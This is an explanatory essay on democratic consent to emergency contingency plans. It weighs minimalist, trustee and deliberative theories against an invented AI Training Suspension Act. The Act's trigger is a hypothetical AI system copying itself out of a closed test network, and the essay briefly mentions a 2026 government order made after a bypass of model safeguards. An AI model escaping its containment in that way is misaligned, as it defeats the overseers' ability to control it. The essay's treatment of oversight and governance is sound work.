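# Contingency Plans and Democratic Consent: Is an Election Enough, or Must the Public Understand the Plan?

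## What does it mean to authorize a drastic response before it is needed?

A contingency plan is a government's advance decision about who will do what if a stated event occurs. Governments draw up such plans for pandemics, floods, wars and bank failures. Many plans only assign tasks, such as which ministry takes the lead or who calls the hospitals. Some also permit an official to do something that the law would normally forbid. That permission is an advance authorization, and the event that brings it into force is its trigger. The permitted action is often a drastic response, meaning one that overrides ordinary rights or rules and is costly or hard to reverse, such as closing every business in a city or forcing a company to shut down its artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

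Legislators tend to grant emergency powers in quiet years, and an official may use one a decade later on people who first hear of it that day. Political theorists disagree about what makes this acceptable in a democracy. Some think winning an election gives politicians all the authority they need to plan on the public's behalf, while others think the public has to know of the plan and weigh it first. Fossum and Lord (2023), in *A democratic audit for Europe in times of emergency*, ask what it would take for citizens to control, as equals, the laws that apply in emergencies.

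### The four parts of an advance authorization

Suppose a parliament passes an AI Training Suspension Act. (Training is the long computing run in which developers build up a system's abilities.) A national testing institute regularly places the country's most capable AI systems inside a closed network and checks whether they can copy themselves to an outside computer without human help. A system that succeeds in three out of ten attempts fails the test. The technology minister may then order companies to stop training anything more capable than the system that failed.

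| Part | Question | In the invented Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What has to happen? | A system copies itself out of the closed network in three of ten attempts |
| Decider | Who may then act? | The technology minister |
| Permitted action | What may the decider do? | Suspend the training of more capable systems, and nothing else |
| Check or end date | Who can stop it, and when does it end? | Companies can go to court; an order lapses after 30 days unless parliament extends it; the Act lapses after five years unless parliament renews it |

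Drafters can write a trigger as a measurable result, as here, or as a judgment ("if the minister believes that public safety is at serious risk"). A measurable trigger limits the minister's discretion, but the danger may take a form that the test does not measure. Looser wording covers more events but lets the minister decide whether there is an emergency at all. People can still dispute measurable triggers. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) discusses "if-then commitments", in which AI developers promise a stated safety measure once a system reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. The levels that developers publish differ substantially, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a system has reached one.

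In the invented Act, the institute runs the test and the minister signs the order. Keeping those jobs apart is an old idea. Fossum and Lord describe a "neo-Roman" model of emergency power, in which one body declares the emergency and another wields the power. The scholars John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino trace this model to the constitution of ancient Rome. They find that modern legislatures have mostly moved to ordinary statutes that delegate special, temporary powers to the executive. The invented Act is a statute of this kind, but it keeps some of the Roman separation of roles.

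Standards exist for both the permitted action and when it should end. Fossum and Lord collect the rules that European states have committed to through the Council of Europe and the United Nations. An authorization should state the reasons for the power, its content, its duration, and how parliament and the courts will control it. Officials should restrict rights no more than the emergency requires. Time limits normally run from about 10 to 90 days, after which the executive should go back to parliament. Thirty days is well within that range. The Act's five-year limit is a sunset clause, which would end the power on a fixed date unless legislators renewed it, even if no minister had ever used it.

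In June 2026, without any statute of this sort, the United States Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, as Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards, but it disclosed no specific national-security finding, published no directive and stated no legal basis. Access returned in stages and was fully restored by July 1. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Outsiders knew who had made the decision and what action was taken, but they had no text from which to learn exactly what had triggered the order or what would end it.

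### The right to decide, and the belief that someone has it

A company that receives a suspension order under the invented Act might wonder whether the minister has the right to issue it, and whether the public thinks she does. Normative legitimacy is the right itself. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an official made a decision rightfully, which researchers measure with surveys or by watching whether people comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that the sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy entirely as belief. Philosophers such as John Rawls instead ask whether a state's use of coercive power is justified.

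A minister can have the right to use emergency powers without the public believing she has it, and the public can believe it when she doesn't. A popular minister could suspend training without the failed test the Act requires and still enjoy wide approval, while an unpopular one could follow the Act exactly and be defied. The dispute about elections and public understanding is mainly about the right, so a survey showing that people accept emergency powers does not settle it. Beliefs still matter, partly because orders work only if people comply. They also matter to the right itself if the political theorist David Beetham is correct that power is legitimate when rulers can justify it in terms of their subjects' own beliefs. Legitimacy is also a weaker standard than correctness. On Rawls's account an institution can be legitimate and unjust, and the minister might likewise have every right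 to suspend training and be making a bad mistake.

### Three views of what democracy requires

Minimalists hold that democracy means choosing and peacefully removing rulers through competitive elections, and that it requires nothing more of voters. On this view, a law is democratic if a freely elected legislature passes it by the established procedure, even if nobody outside the chamber followed the debate.

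A minimalist would therefore ask whether the election was free, whether parliament kept to its own rules, and whether voters can still vote the government out. This test is more demanding than it may seem. The political scientist Przeworski (2024), who defends the minimalist view in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, counts civil and political rights, neutral election machinery and the rule of law among the conditions for free choice. A minimalist would object if the Act let the minister disable a rival party's campaign software, but would not object that few voters had heard of the Act.

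Trustee theorists, who draw on the eighteenth-century British politician Edmund Burke, hold that representatives should act on their own judgment of the public's interest, even when the public disagrees or has no opinion. On this view, voters judge their representatives at the next election but do not instruct them between elections.

A trustee theorist would ask whether the members of parliament used any judgment. For example, they might have questioned the engineers who designed the test, or asked what losses a month without training would cause and who would bear them. An Act that members passed without reading would fail this standard, though it would satisfy a minimalist if the vote followed the proper procedure.

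Deliberative theorists hold that a binding decision is legitimate only if it rests on reasons that the public can and does examine. Winning an election gives officials the power to decide, but they still owe citizens those reasons.

Deliberative democrats would ask the government to publish the test, its known errors, the expected cost of a suspension and the best arguments against having the power. They would also want a setting where citizens could weigh all this, and some sign that citizens had done so. Theorists disagree about how much of a sign is needed. Followers of Kant and Rawls mostly look for reasons that all reasonable people could accept, which a philosopher could check by reading the Act. Followers of Rousseau look for actual participation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberative democracy as a combination of the two, and the phrase "can and does" covers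 both.

Minimalists and trustee theorists both rely on electoral delegation. This is the authority officials hold because they, or the people who appointed them, won an election, regardless of what voters knew about the particular decision. Deliberative theorists also want informed public attention, which means that many citizens, or a representative sample, know of a plan, understand its main drawbacks and have weighed it.

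### Four levels of public involvement

"The public knew" can mean different things. At the lowest level, it means the power is in a published Act that anyone can read, though perhaps only lawyers and AI companies do. The June 2026 directive did not meet even this standard.

At the next level, the press and the opposition have debated the power. Newspapers have explained the test, and an opposition member has argued that a month's suspension would let foreign companies take the lead. People who follow politics have heard both sides.

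At the next level up, a mini-public has weighed the power. A mini-public is a group of citizens chosen by lot who learn about an issue, discuss it and report a judgment. A hundred people might spend four weekends hearing from the institute, the companies and their critics, and then vote on whether the minister should have the power. The rest of the country may know nothing about it, but the vote gives an estimate of latent opinion, the judgment that an inattentive public would form if someone drew its attention to the issue.

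At the highest level, most voters understand the power: they could say roughly what sets it off and what it would cost.

The levels do not always come in this order, since a mini-public could study an Act that the newspapers had ignored. Wide debate can also leave most people knowing little more than a slogan about a kill switch. Minimalists can accept public law as enough, and so can trustee theorists, although a good debate helps representatives judge. Deliberative theorists require at least open debate, and they disagree about whether the verdict of a hundred citizens can stand in for that of millions.

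*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 study of AI governance, contains a comparable scale for legitimacy. The top grade is for arrangements that are democratically authorized through a deliberative legislative process and justified in terms that people of different outlooks could reasonably accept. The bottom grade is for arrangements that wield quasi-governmental authority with no democratic authorization. Because the scale covers what legislators do and the reasons they give, an Act that hardly any voter had heard of could earn the top grade, so a separate scale for the public's part is useful.

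### Why contingency plans strain every theory of consent

Since the seventeenth century, many philosophers have treated the consent of the governed as the main source of a state's right to rule. John Locke allowed that consent could be tacit, which later writers often take to mean that people agree to a state's laws by continuing to live under them. This is somewhat plausible for a tax or a speed limit, because people encounter the law every week and could complain. The invented Act affects nobody until a system fails the test. Silence about it could mean approval, but it is at least as likely that people have never heard of it.

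The emergency is also hypothetical when the plan is made, and the real one seldom matches what was planned for. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate spread by people without symptoms, which came to define Covid-19. A citizen who had read and approved of the influenza plan would have approved measures against a different disease, and it is hard to say how much that approval meant for the response to Covid-19.

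Rawls, reading Locke, separated the "originating consent" that sets up a political authority from the "joining consent" that people give as they judge its performance over time. A sunset clause could be a way to get joining consent, since each new parliament has to decide whether to keep the power, but parliament cannot judge the performance of a power that no one has used. Legislators who renew the Act in year five know little more about how it would work than those who passed it.

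An emergency may also leave no time to ask the public again. Fossum and Lord conclude that where public control is difficult during an emergency, it has to come before or after. Control afterwards has limits when the response is drastic. A court can void a suspension order and voters can remove the minister, but neither can give a company back the month it lost, or repair the harm if the minister hesitated and the danger was real.

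A law passes Kant's test if everyone could have agreed to it, even if they never did. The test suits hypothetical events well, and the invented Act might pass it. The philosopher John Simmons objects that such a test shows at most that a state's power is morally justified, and that only actual consent makes it legitimate. By his argument, the Act could be a good plan that nobody authorized. Minimalists and trustee theorists mostly avoid this problem because they ask voters to choose the planners, not to approve the plan. Deliberative theorists cannot avoid it, so they have to find a time for real scrutiny before the event.

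### Why AI raises the question now

AI could leave less time than most emergencies do. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider whether AI systems could take over the research that improves AI and compress years of progress into months or less. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. On one estimate, which assumes full automation and no other bottlenecks, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would eventually take about five weeks. If a parliament then needed two months to pass a suspension law, AI would advance by well over a year's worth of today's progress in the meantime. They conclude that governments must prepare in advance and activate their preparations as evidence comes in, and they warn that a badly drafted power could let a government slow every company except a favored one. *The Closing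 Window* (2026) gives another reason for haste, which is that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to control the hardware that could run it, and this is much harder than preventing its training. The United States has no federal statute that allocates a power to halt AI, according to Perez, although Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that a bill to give the Department of Homeland Security one was pending in late November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll from that month's congressional elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question did not separate the two, and the answers do not show how many of those voters had heard of a shutdown power.

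## Why might winning an election be enough?

Suppose parliament passes the AI Training Suspension Act and almost nobody outside the chamber notices. A government lawyer defending the vote could make two different arguments. One is that the public can vote the government out at the next election, and until then whoever holds office has the authority to make plans. The other is that voters chose their representatives to study such questions for them, and the representatives did so. Politicians often make both arguments together, but one can be true of a plan when the other is not.

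### Authority from competition and removal

The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave the minimalist argument its modern form in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He rejected what he called the classical doctrine of democracy, in which the people decide issues by electing representatives to carry out their will. He doubted that such a will existed, because people differ over ultimate values, and even those who share an aim, such as health, disagree about vaccination. Most people also have only vague impressions of national affairs, and politicians and interest groups can shape those impressions much as advertisers do. Schumpeter argued instead that in a democracy leaders compete for votes, the winners decide, and voters normally control them only by declining to re-elect them.

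Schumpeter also thought that people sometimes prefer a decision they could never have reached together. His example is Napoleon's religious settlement of 1801 and 1802. French Catholics and anticlericals could not have compromised on their own, but both could live with terms that Napoleon imposed. Similarly, AI companies and their critics might accept a trigger set by parliament even if they had failed for years to agree on one. But the example gives elections little support, since Schumpeter himself described Napoleon as a military dictator.

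The philosopher Karl Popper cared less about who rules than about how a country gets rid of its rulers. In an essay for Der Spiegel (1987), he divided all states into those where people can remove a government without bloodshed and those where they cannot. In *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988), he defended a theory of democracy that does not describe it as the rule of the people.

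Przeworski's *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999) explains why peaceful removal matters with a thought experiment in which a coin toss decides who governs. Voters could not reward or punish anyone, yet the parties might still keep the peace because each expects a turn in office. In an invented example, two parties divide 100 units of public money every term, and the winner takes 70. A revolt would bring the losing party an average of 40 a term, after its costs. Accepting defeat would bring it only 30 this term, but with a fair coin it could expect an average of 50 in each later term. Over three terms, it would receive an average of 130 by accepting defeat and 120 by revolting.

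If the coin is loaded so that the losing party wins one toss in ten, its average future term is worth 34, and revolt is the better choice from the start. An emergency power could reduce the losing party's chances in this way if ministers used it to shut down companies that fund the opposition.

Przeworski then asks why the parties don't agree on a permanent division instead of taking turns. He answers that no agreement can cover every future event. Someone has to decide the cases it leaves out, and a ruler who always decided them could use them to weaken everyone else until the agreement was worthless. The parties therefore settle what they can in advance and take turns deciding the rest. This is close to a theory of emergency powers. The drafters of the Act cannot foresee every way an AI system might become dangerous, so an official will have to decide cases the text does not cover. A minimalist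 can accept this because the official will not hold office permanently.

Discussion can improve a decision, but if people still disagree once the arguments run out, some of them must obey against their own reasons. Przeworski holds that the count of votes authorizes this coercion, however good the reasons for the decision are. He doesn't think that people owe obedience because they took part, either. An election shows each side roughly how many people would resist it and over what, which gives winners a reason for restraint and losers a reason to wait.

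The American judge Richard Posner defended a similar view in *Law, Pragmatism, and Democracy* (2003). He compared voters to consumers, who can stop buying from a company that makes bad cars without knowing how to build one. He also thought that most people's time is better spent on work and family than on political debate. The comparison is weak for contingency plans, because drivers learn what is wrong with a car by driving it, but nobody finds out what is wrong with a suspension power until a minister uses it. Schumpeter had already raised this difficulty, writing that advertising cannot sell a bad cigarette forever, but that the public cannot try out many fateful political decisions at leisure and at moderate cost. A later section considers the evidence on whether voters nonetheless punish poor preparation.

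### Authority from judgment and duty

The trustee argument starts from what representatives owe their constituents. On November 3, 1774, Bristol declared Henry Cruger and Edmund Burke elected to the House of Commons. Cruger told the voters that their instructions should bind their members. Burke disagreed in *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. He accepted that constituents' wishes should carry great weight and that he should put their interest before his own. But he told them that a representative "owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment", and that he would betray them by giving it up to their opinion. Lawmaking, he argued, is a matter of reason, and it makes no sense for one group of people to hear the arguments while another, perhaps three hundred miles away, decides. He called Parliament a deliberative assembly of one nation with a single interest, which its members had to find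 by discussion.

Schumpeter cites Burke with approval for the rule that voters should not instruct their representatives, which may be one reason people treat the two arguments as one. But their premises conflict. Burke believed that the nation has a common good that members of Parliament can discover, while Schumpeter denied that there is any common good everyone could agree on.

Burke and Schumpeter also disagree about secrecy. Burke wanted "the most unreserved communication" between a member and his constituents. Schumpeter observed, with little apparent regret, that successful democracies have resisted "political back-seat driving" even by conducting secret diplomacy and lying about their intentions. If the government hid the Act's test results to keep the public from interfering, Schumpeter would see this as ordinary democratic practice, while a follower of Burke would see a representative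 failing in his duty.

Burke objected to voters' instructions because they settle a question before the discussion that ought to settle it. His objection also applies to a law that forces a minister to respond in a fixed way to an event ten years off, since it would bind her much as Cruger wanted voters to bind their members. A trustee theorist should therefore prefer laws like the invented Act, which lets the minister suspend training after a failed test but does not require it.

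Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), tried to define the trustee's duty without making the voters irrelevant. She noticed that some theories define representation by how it begins, with voters conferring authority, and others by how it ends, with representatives answering for what they did. Neither kind covers what a representative should do in between. For Pitkin, representing people means acting in their interest while being responsive to them. A representative may go against their wishes, but if she does so persistently, she needs a good reason based on their interest and should be able to explain it.

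On Pitkin's account, representation requires institutions that are ready to respond when the public wants something, but it does not require the public to be active all the time. A little-noticed Act could therefore qualify if citizens could easily challenge it later. Pitkin also thought that the more a question depends on what people value, rather than on facts that experts can establish, the more a representative should consult the public instead of relying on her own judgment. The invented Act raises both kinds of question. Whether a system can copy itself out of a closed network is a technical matter, but how much lost medical research or income a country should accept to reduce the danger depends on what people value.

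### Why most voters will not study the plan

Minimalists and trustee theorists both expect the public to know little. Schumpeter explained this ignorance by arguing that the typical citizen puts less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge. A bridge player has a definite task and immediately suffers for every mistake, but neither is true of a citizen thinking about foreign policy. Schumpeter added that even a lawyer who studies a brief carefully will read the political news carelessly. More information does not help much, since people already had plenty of it.

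In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs compares the time a voter spends learning about policy with the benefit she can expect from it. That benefit is the difference a better vote would make to her, multiplied by the chance that her vote decides the election. When the benefit is worth less to her than the time, she does better to stay uninformed, which economists call rational ignorance.

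Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated in *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (2012) that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. The table shows what a vote for a party with a better plan for an AI emergency is worth under different assumptions.

| What the voter counts | Total at stake | Expected value of one vote |
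|---|---|---|
| Her own loss of $10,000 | $10,000 | About one-sixtieth of a cent |
| $50 for each of 300 million people | $15 billion | $250 |
| The same $50 each, if the emergency has a 5% chance of happening | $750 million | $12.50 |

A selfish voter has almost no reason to read the Act. A voter who cares about her fellow citizens has a fair reason to vote, but a weaker one to study this plan. The $12.50 is the value of her vote if she already votes for the better party. An evening spent reading the Act would be worth $1.25 if it had a one in ten chance of switching her vote to the better party. In a few close states, the chance of casting the deciding vote was closer to 1 in 10 million, which would multiply these figures by six. If both parties support the same plan, the value falls to zero.

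So it seems unfair to blame citizens for not having read the Act, especially since governments have dozens of such plans. But their ignorance can still do harm. The arithmetic concerns one voter at a time, and millions of people who each reasonably ignore a bad plan will suffer when a minister uses it. The arithmetic also doesn't apply to people whose attention has more effect. A legislator on a small committee may well cast a deciding vote on the Act, a journalist can inform a million readers with a week's work, and each member of a mini-public is one voice in perhaps a hundred.

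The companies have the strongest reason to pay attention. A developer that would lose $100 million in a month without training can easily afford lawyers to read every clause. Downs himself concluded that governments hear more from producers than from consumers, because people focus on the policies that affect how they earn their living. When the public knows nothing of a plan, its drafters may hear mainly from the firms it would restrain, which is a particular problem for the trustee argument.

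### When officials decide better without an election ahead

An informed official may be tempted to do what sounds right to uninformed voters. Economists and political scientists call this pandering, and they have built formal models to study when it happens and whether unelected officials would do better.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* (2004) models an official who chooses between two actions and knows which is better for the public. Voters know only that one action, the popular one, is more likely to be right. Some officials want what the public wants and others want the opposite, and voters cannot tell them apart. An election comes before anyone can see how the decision turned out.

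Suppose, for illustration, that the public favors leaving AI training alone, that this is the right choice 60% of the time, and that 80% of officials share the public's interest. The chance of a good decision then depends on who decides and on whether the official cares more about keeping her job than about making the right decision.

| Who decides | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| The public, by direct vote | 60% | 60% |
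| An official who never faces voters | 80% | 80% |
| An official who faces voters but follows her own view | 80% | 83% |
| An official who faces voters and panders | 60% | 80% |

An election helps when officials follow their own views. Voters keep officials who took the popular action and replace the others, and since the popular action is usually right, those they keep are slightly more likely to share the voters' interest. This explains the rise to 83%. But if officials care more about another term than about this decision, they all take the popular action, and voters learn nothing about them. The first-term decision is then no better than a direct vote. In the second term, officials face no further election and act on their own views.

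Maskin and Tirole conclude that insulating officials from elections helps most when voters are poorly informed, the relevant information is hard to acquire, and the results of a decision take a long time to appear. Decisions about suspending AI training meet all three conditions. But they also conclude that elected officials should keep the most important decisions and that unelected officials should have narrower discretion. The invented Act roughly follows this advice, since an unelected institute runs the test and an elected government decides whether to act on the result.

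In *Leadership and Pandering* (2001), Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts assume that every leader wants what is good for the public but that leaders differ in skill. Even then, a leader may set aside her own information and do the popular thing when the race is close enough for the decision to matter and voters are unlikely to learn before polling day whether she chose well. A leader who is far ahead or far behind has little reason to pander. Contingency plans are especially open to this kind of pandering, because the event they prepare for usually hasn't happened by the next election, so voters have no result to judge.

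In *Delegates or Trustees?* (2009), Justin Fox and Shotts model voters who are unsure both of what a politician wants and of how good her judgment is. If voters worry mainly about her aims, they reward popular choices, and she follows their opinion even when she knows better. If they worry mainly about her competence, they can reward her for acting on what she knows. The same electoral rules can produce a delegate or a trustee, depending on what voters are looking for, so a trustee theorist can't assume that winning an election makes a politician a trustee.

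All of these models are deductions from assumptions, and their results depend heavily on the assumption that officials know more than voters. If only half of the officials in the table shared the public's interest, an insulated official would choose well half the time, and a direct vote would beat her. The same would be true if she shared the public's interest but could only guess at the right answer. A minister might do little better than guess in the first weeks of an AI capability jump.

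### Latent opinion and alarms

Some political scientists think voters can influence decisions they have never heard of. V. O. Key argued in *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961) that politicians pay close attention to latent opinion because they worry about what voters would think if an opponent publicized a decision. Schumpeter made a similar point when he described group wishes that lie dormant for decades until a political leader takes them up.

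In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), R. Douglas Arnold argues that members of Congress deciding how to vote consider both the citizens already following an issue and the latent opinion of those who might start to if a rival campaigned on it. Members have most to fear when voters could trace a harm back to them. To do that, voters must notice the harm, connect it to something the government did, and find out how the member voted. A botched suspension of AI training would easily meet these conditions, because the shutdown would be obvious, a minister would have signed the order, and parliament would have a record of the vote. The harm from having no plan is much harder to trace to any one legislator. Politicians who respond to latent opinion may therefore take more care over how they use an emergency power than over whether the country has one when it needs it.

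The public also depends on other people to raise the issue. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for a legislature to supervise officials. It can use "police patrols", inspecting samples of their work for mistakes, or "fire alarms", rules that let citizens, companies and pressure groups examine decisions and complain about them. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress's apparent neglect of oversight was mostly a sensible preference for fire alarms, which take up less of legislators' time and direct them to problems that somebody cares about.

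In the invented Act, the right to go to court works as an alarm, and the companies will certainly use it if the minister goes too far. It won't help if she does too little, because when a system fails the test and she takes no action, the companies have no reason to complain and nobody else may know about the failure. A law could fix this by requiring the institute to report every failed test to the leader of the opposition. This kind of oversight also doesn't work for a power that the government keeps secret, because nobody can complain about it until somebody feels its effects.

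John Zaller applied the idea to journalism in *A New Standard of News Quality* (2003). He thought the news should work like a burglar alarm, alerting busy people to problems that need their attention, since it was unrealistic to expect it to give them everything an ideal citizen should know. Another political scientist, Lance Bennett, replied that the alarm in commercial news never stops ringing, so people have little reason to believe it. Contingency plans pose a further problem because reporters usually write about an emergency only once it has begun. A sunset clause could help, since a renewal vote every five years would give reporters a reason to write about a power that no one has used.

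This middle position gives inattentive citizens some protection, but it depends on politicians guessing correctly what people would think. Politicians have had plenty of practice at this on familiar issues such as taxes, but they have much less to go on when guessing how voters would judge a halt to AI training. They may instead follow the lobby they hear from most.

### What each view should reject

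A minimalist can object to some plans that a freely elected parliament passes. Przeworski asks the losers of an election to accept defeat because defeat is temporary. Americans who thought the 2000 presidential election a disaster could look forward to 2004, and when they did worse then, to 2008. If a new majority cannot undo a plan, the defeat is no longer temporary. A minimalist should therefore object if the Act required a two-thirds vote for repeal, or if a government wrote the power into a treaty that its successors could not leave. She should also object to a secret power, because voters cannot remove a government for a decision they cannot discover.

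Emergency powers also need a time limit. Schumpeter thought that in troubled times a democracy could reasonably give one leader a monopoly of power, as ancient Rome did. If the monopoly is limited to a fixed period or a short emergency, democracy is only suspended, but without such a limit the system becomes a dictatorship. He expected that power without a time limit would tend to lose its other limits too. The invented Act meets this condition, with its 30-day orders and five-year expiry.

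It is less clear what minimalists should think about plans with permanent effects. Suppose the Act allowed the minister to destroy a company's most capable systems, which repealing the Act might not undo. Minimalists accept that elected governments may go to war, even though the deaths are permanent, so they can hardly object to every irreversible act. Their objection is strongest when the permanent effect is on the competition for power, for example if the minister destroyed a system that opposition parties relied on but left the government's own alone.

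Minimalists about democracy will be less worried by public silence. In the Democracy Paradox podcast interview *Adam Przeworski Asks Who Decides What is Democratic* (2025), Przeworski says that a quiet public may just be satisfied. But as with tacit consent, silence means little when a power has not yet affected anybody.

Trustee theorists have a different worry, because they need officials whose interests match the public's. Ministers who hold shares in AI companies, or legislators who depend on those companies for donations or local jobs, no longer offer the unbiased judgment that Burke promised. Officials' interests can also differ from the public's because of timing, since a minister pays for preparation this year and a successor from another party may get the credit. Burke's idea of a single national interest is also hard to apply to a suspension, which might put engineers out of work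 while protecting people who will never learn that they were in danger.

Burke's career shows how trustee and minimalist judgments can differ. According to an editor's note to the *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, he acted on his principles and displeased his constituents so much that he could not win in 1780. He withdrew, accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, and stayed in Parliament until 1794. The editor thinks Burke may well have been right on the issues that cost him Bristol. If so, a trustee theorist can be glad that the country kept a man of good judgment, though a minimalist would point out that a nobleman had put him back after the voters found a way to remove him.

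### Elections as a guard against capture

In *The Power of the Multitude* (2018), the political theorist Samuel Bagg accepts most of the unflattering findings about voters but still defends elections. He argues that competitive elections, universal suffrage and a state with real discretionary power each make state capture harder, meaning that one faction is less able to use the state's power for its own ends at others' expense. He does not claim that voters choose wisely or have an inherent right to an equal say.

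Bagg reaches this conclusion by comparing elections with proposed replacements. The philosopher Daniel Bell has defended a system in which leaders rise on merit, without elections for the top posts. Bagg replies that political merit is vague, so those already in charge can define it to suit themselves and promote their allies. The philosopher Jason Brennan has suggested giving the vote only to people who can show some political knowledge. Whoever designed the qualification could then choose who votes. A party with a small, temporary majority might make that majority last by setting the educational requirement at the level that excluded most of its opponents' voters.

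Elections restrain incumbents even when voters know very little, because a government that isn't sure of winning has to expect that its rivals may inherit whatever powers it creates. A well-organized opposition can also resist attempts to change the rules in the government's favor. Bagg gives some weight to officials' principles too, but doesn't want to rely on them alone.

On this account, the important question about a contingency plan is whether the government could use the power to keep itself in office. Bagg takes from the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes the idea that separating parties matters more than separating branches of government. A parliament controlled by the minister's own party is a weak check on her. The invented Act would be safer if an extension beyond 30 days needed some opposition votes, or if an opposition member chaired the committee that reviews her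 orders.

Bagg also argues that denying the state such powers would not be safer. From 1897 to 1937, the United States Supreme Court repeatedly struck down redistributive laws that large majorities supported, and he thinks this mainly protected a small economic elite. Private groups that no government can restrain may grow strong enough to capture the state. By the same reasoning, if a country never allowed its government to halt AI training, it might be unable to control a few companies.

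Still, his argument only partly supports the view that an election is enough. Bagg believes that the fear of defeat ties politicians very loosely to public opinion, and that voters hold them to account for a narrow range of outcomes at best. He calls electoral democracy indispensable but "profoundly insufficient", and he wants democracy to include more than elections. He accepts that suspending elections may be necessary when the electoral system's existence is threatened, but only temporarily. An AI emergency plan that allowed a government to postpone an election would have to meet those conditions, however dangerous the new systems were.

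## Why might a plan need the public's understanding?

Suppose a system fails the institute's test and the technology minister suspends training for a month. A medical charity had been waiting for the next system to help it look for new antibiotics, and its director asks why she has to wait longer. The minister tells her that parliament passed the Act three years ago and that she can vote against the government at the next election. Minimalists would accept this answer. Trustee theorists would accept it if members of parliament had studied the question before they voted. Deliberative theorists think the government also owed the director its reasons when she could still have argued back.

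### The argument from coercion

Deliberative theorists developed their view in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly with ordinary laws in mind. Applied to a contingency plan that the public never noticed, their argument goes like this:

1. When a government carries out a drastic response, it coerces people.
2. A democratic government may coerce people only if it justifies the coercion to them.
3. To justify something to people, a government must give them reasons that they can examine and challenge.
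4. The public has not examined the reasons for a plan it never noticed.
5. The government has therefore not justified the plan to the public, and has no right to carry it out.

Much of steps 2 and 3 comes from Joshua Cohen's *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989). Cohen imagines an ideal discussion among free and equal people who must give reasons for their proposals. They aim for agreement and vote if they can't reach it. He holds that laws are legitimate if and only if they "could be the object of a free and reasoned agreement among equals". He adds that citizens of such a democracy would want to see for themselves that their laws came from deliberation. The charity's director could not have seen this, even if a parliamentary committee had argued about the Act for weeks.

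Jürgen Habermas reached a similar conclusion about law in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). Every law comes with a threat of force, and people may obey only because they fear it. Habermas holds that a legitimate law must also allow people to obey because they can regard themselves as its authors. They can do so only if everyone the law might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion.

In *Why Deliberative Democracy?* (2004), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue that officials must give their reasons in public, in terms that the people who must obey can understand. A plan can still depend on specialist knowledge, because Gutmann and Thompson allow citizens to rely on experts under two conditions. The experts must explain the basis of their conclusions in a way that citizens can follow, and citizens must have some independent ground for trusting them, such as a good record or a system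 in which rival experts check each other's work. Few people could check whether an AI system had really copied itself out of a closed network, but the invented institute could meet both conditions by publishing a plain account of its test and letting outside engineers repeat it.

Gutmann and Thompson also think that a decision should bind people for a time but stay open to challenge, because even careful deliberation can go wrong. The Act's sunset clause fits this idea well.

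Cristina Lafont (2017) writes in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* that when nobody justifies the rules to people, they stop seeing themselves as equals who govern together and come to feel that others are simply forcing them to comply.

### What a critic can deny

A critic might first deny that the Act coerces the public at all (step 1). The minister's order binds only a few AI companies, whose lawyers have read the whole Act. The director loses something when training stops, but nobody has ordered her to do anything. This matters because deliberative theorists disagree about whether a government must justify a decision to everyone it affects or only to those who are subject to it. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, sees no need to replace the narrower principle with the wider one. Lafont could reply that the director is subject to the Act too, because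 it would apply to her if she began training a powerful system herself. That is true, but it would be little consolation to the director. The critic's objection is weaker against a pandemic plan that lets a minister close every business and keep everyone at home.

Other critics deny that coercion needs this kind of justification (step 2). Przeworski thinks the vote count authorizes coercion. The political theorist Daniela Cammack goes further, arguing that citizens do not owe each other reasons at all. In a symposium on Hélène Landemore's *Open Democracy* (2020), introduced by Jane Mansbridge, she describes telling someone why you hold a view as a gift and a sign of trust, and argues that demanding it takes something away from both people. She thinks citizens do owe each other an equal chance to take part in decisions and to raise beforehand anything they think relevant.

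Cammack's model is the open assembly of ancient Athens, where anyone could speak and most people didn't. She thinks those who stayed away were content to let others decide, because they could have come. But people can't choose to miss a meeting they have never heard of. So although Cammack rejects the deliberative argument, a plan the public hasn't noticed is a problem for her view too.

Critics can also use the word "could" in step 3 against the argument. Cohen's condition resembles Kant's test, which the invented Act might pass even though hardly anyone has discussed it. Philosophers who want actual discussion can answer that officials are poor judges of what others would accept, because the people who draft an emergency power usually believe in it and will find it easy to imagine everyone else being persuaded.

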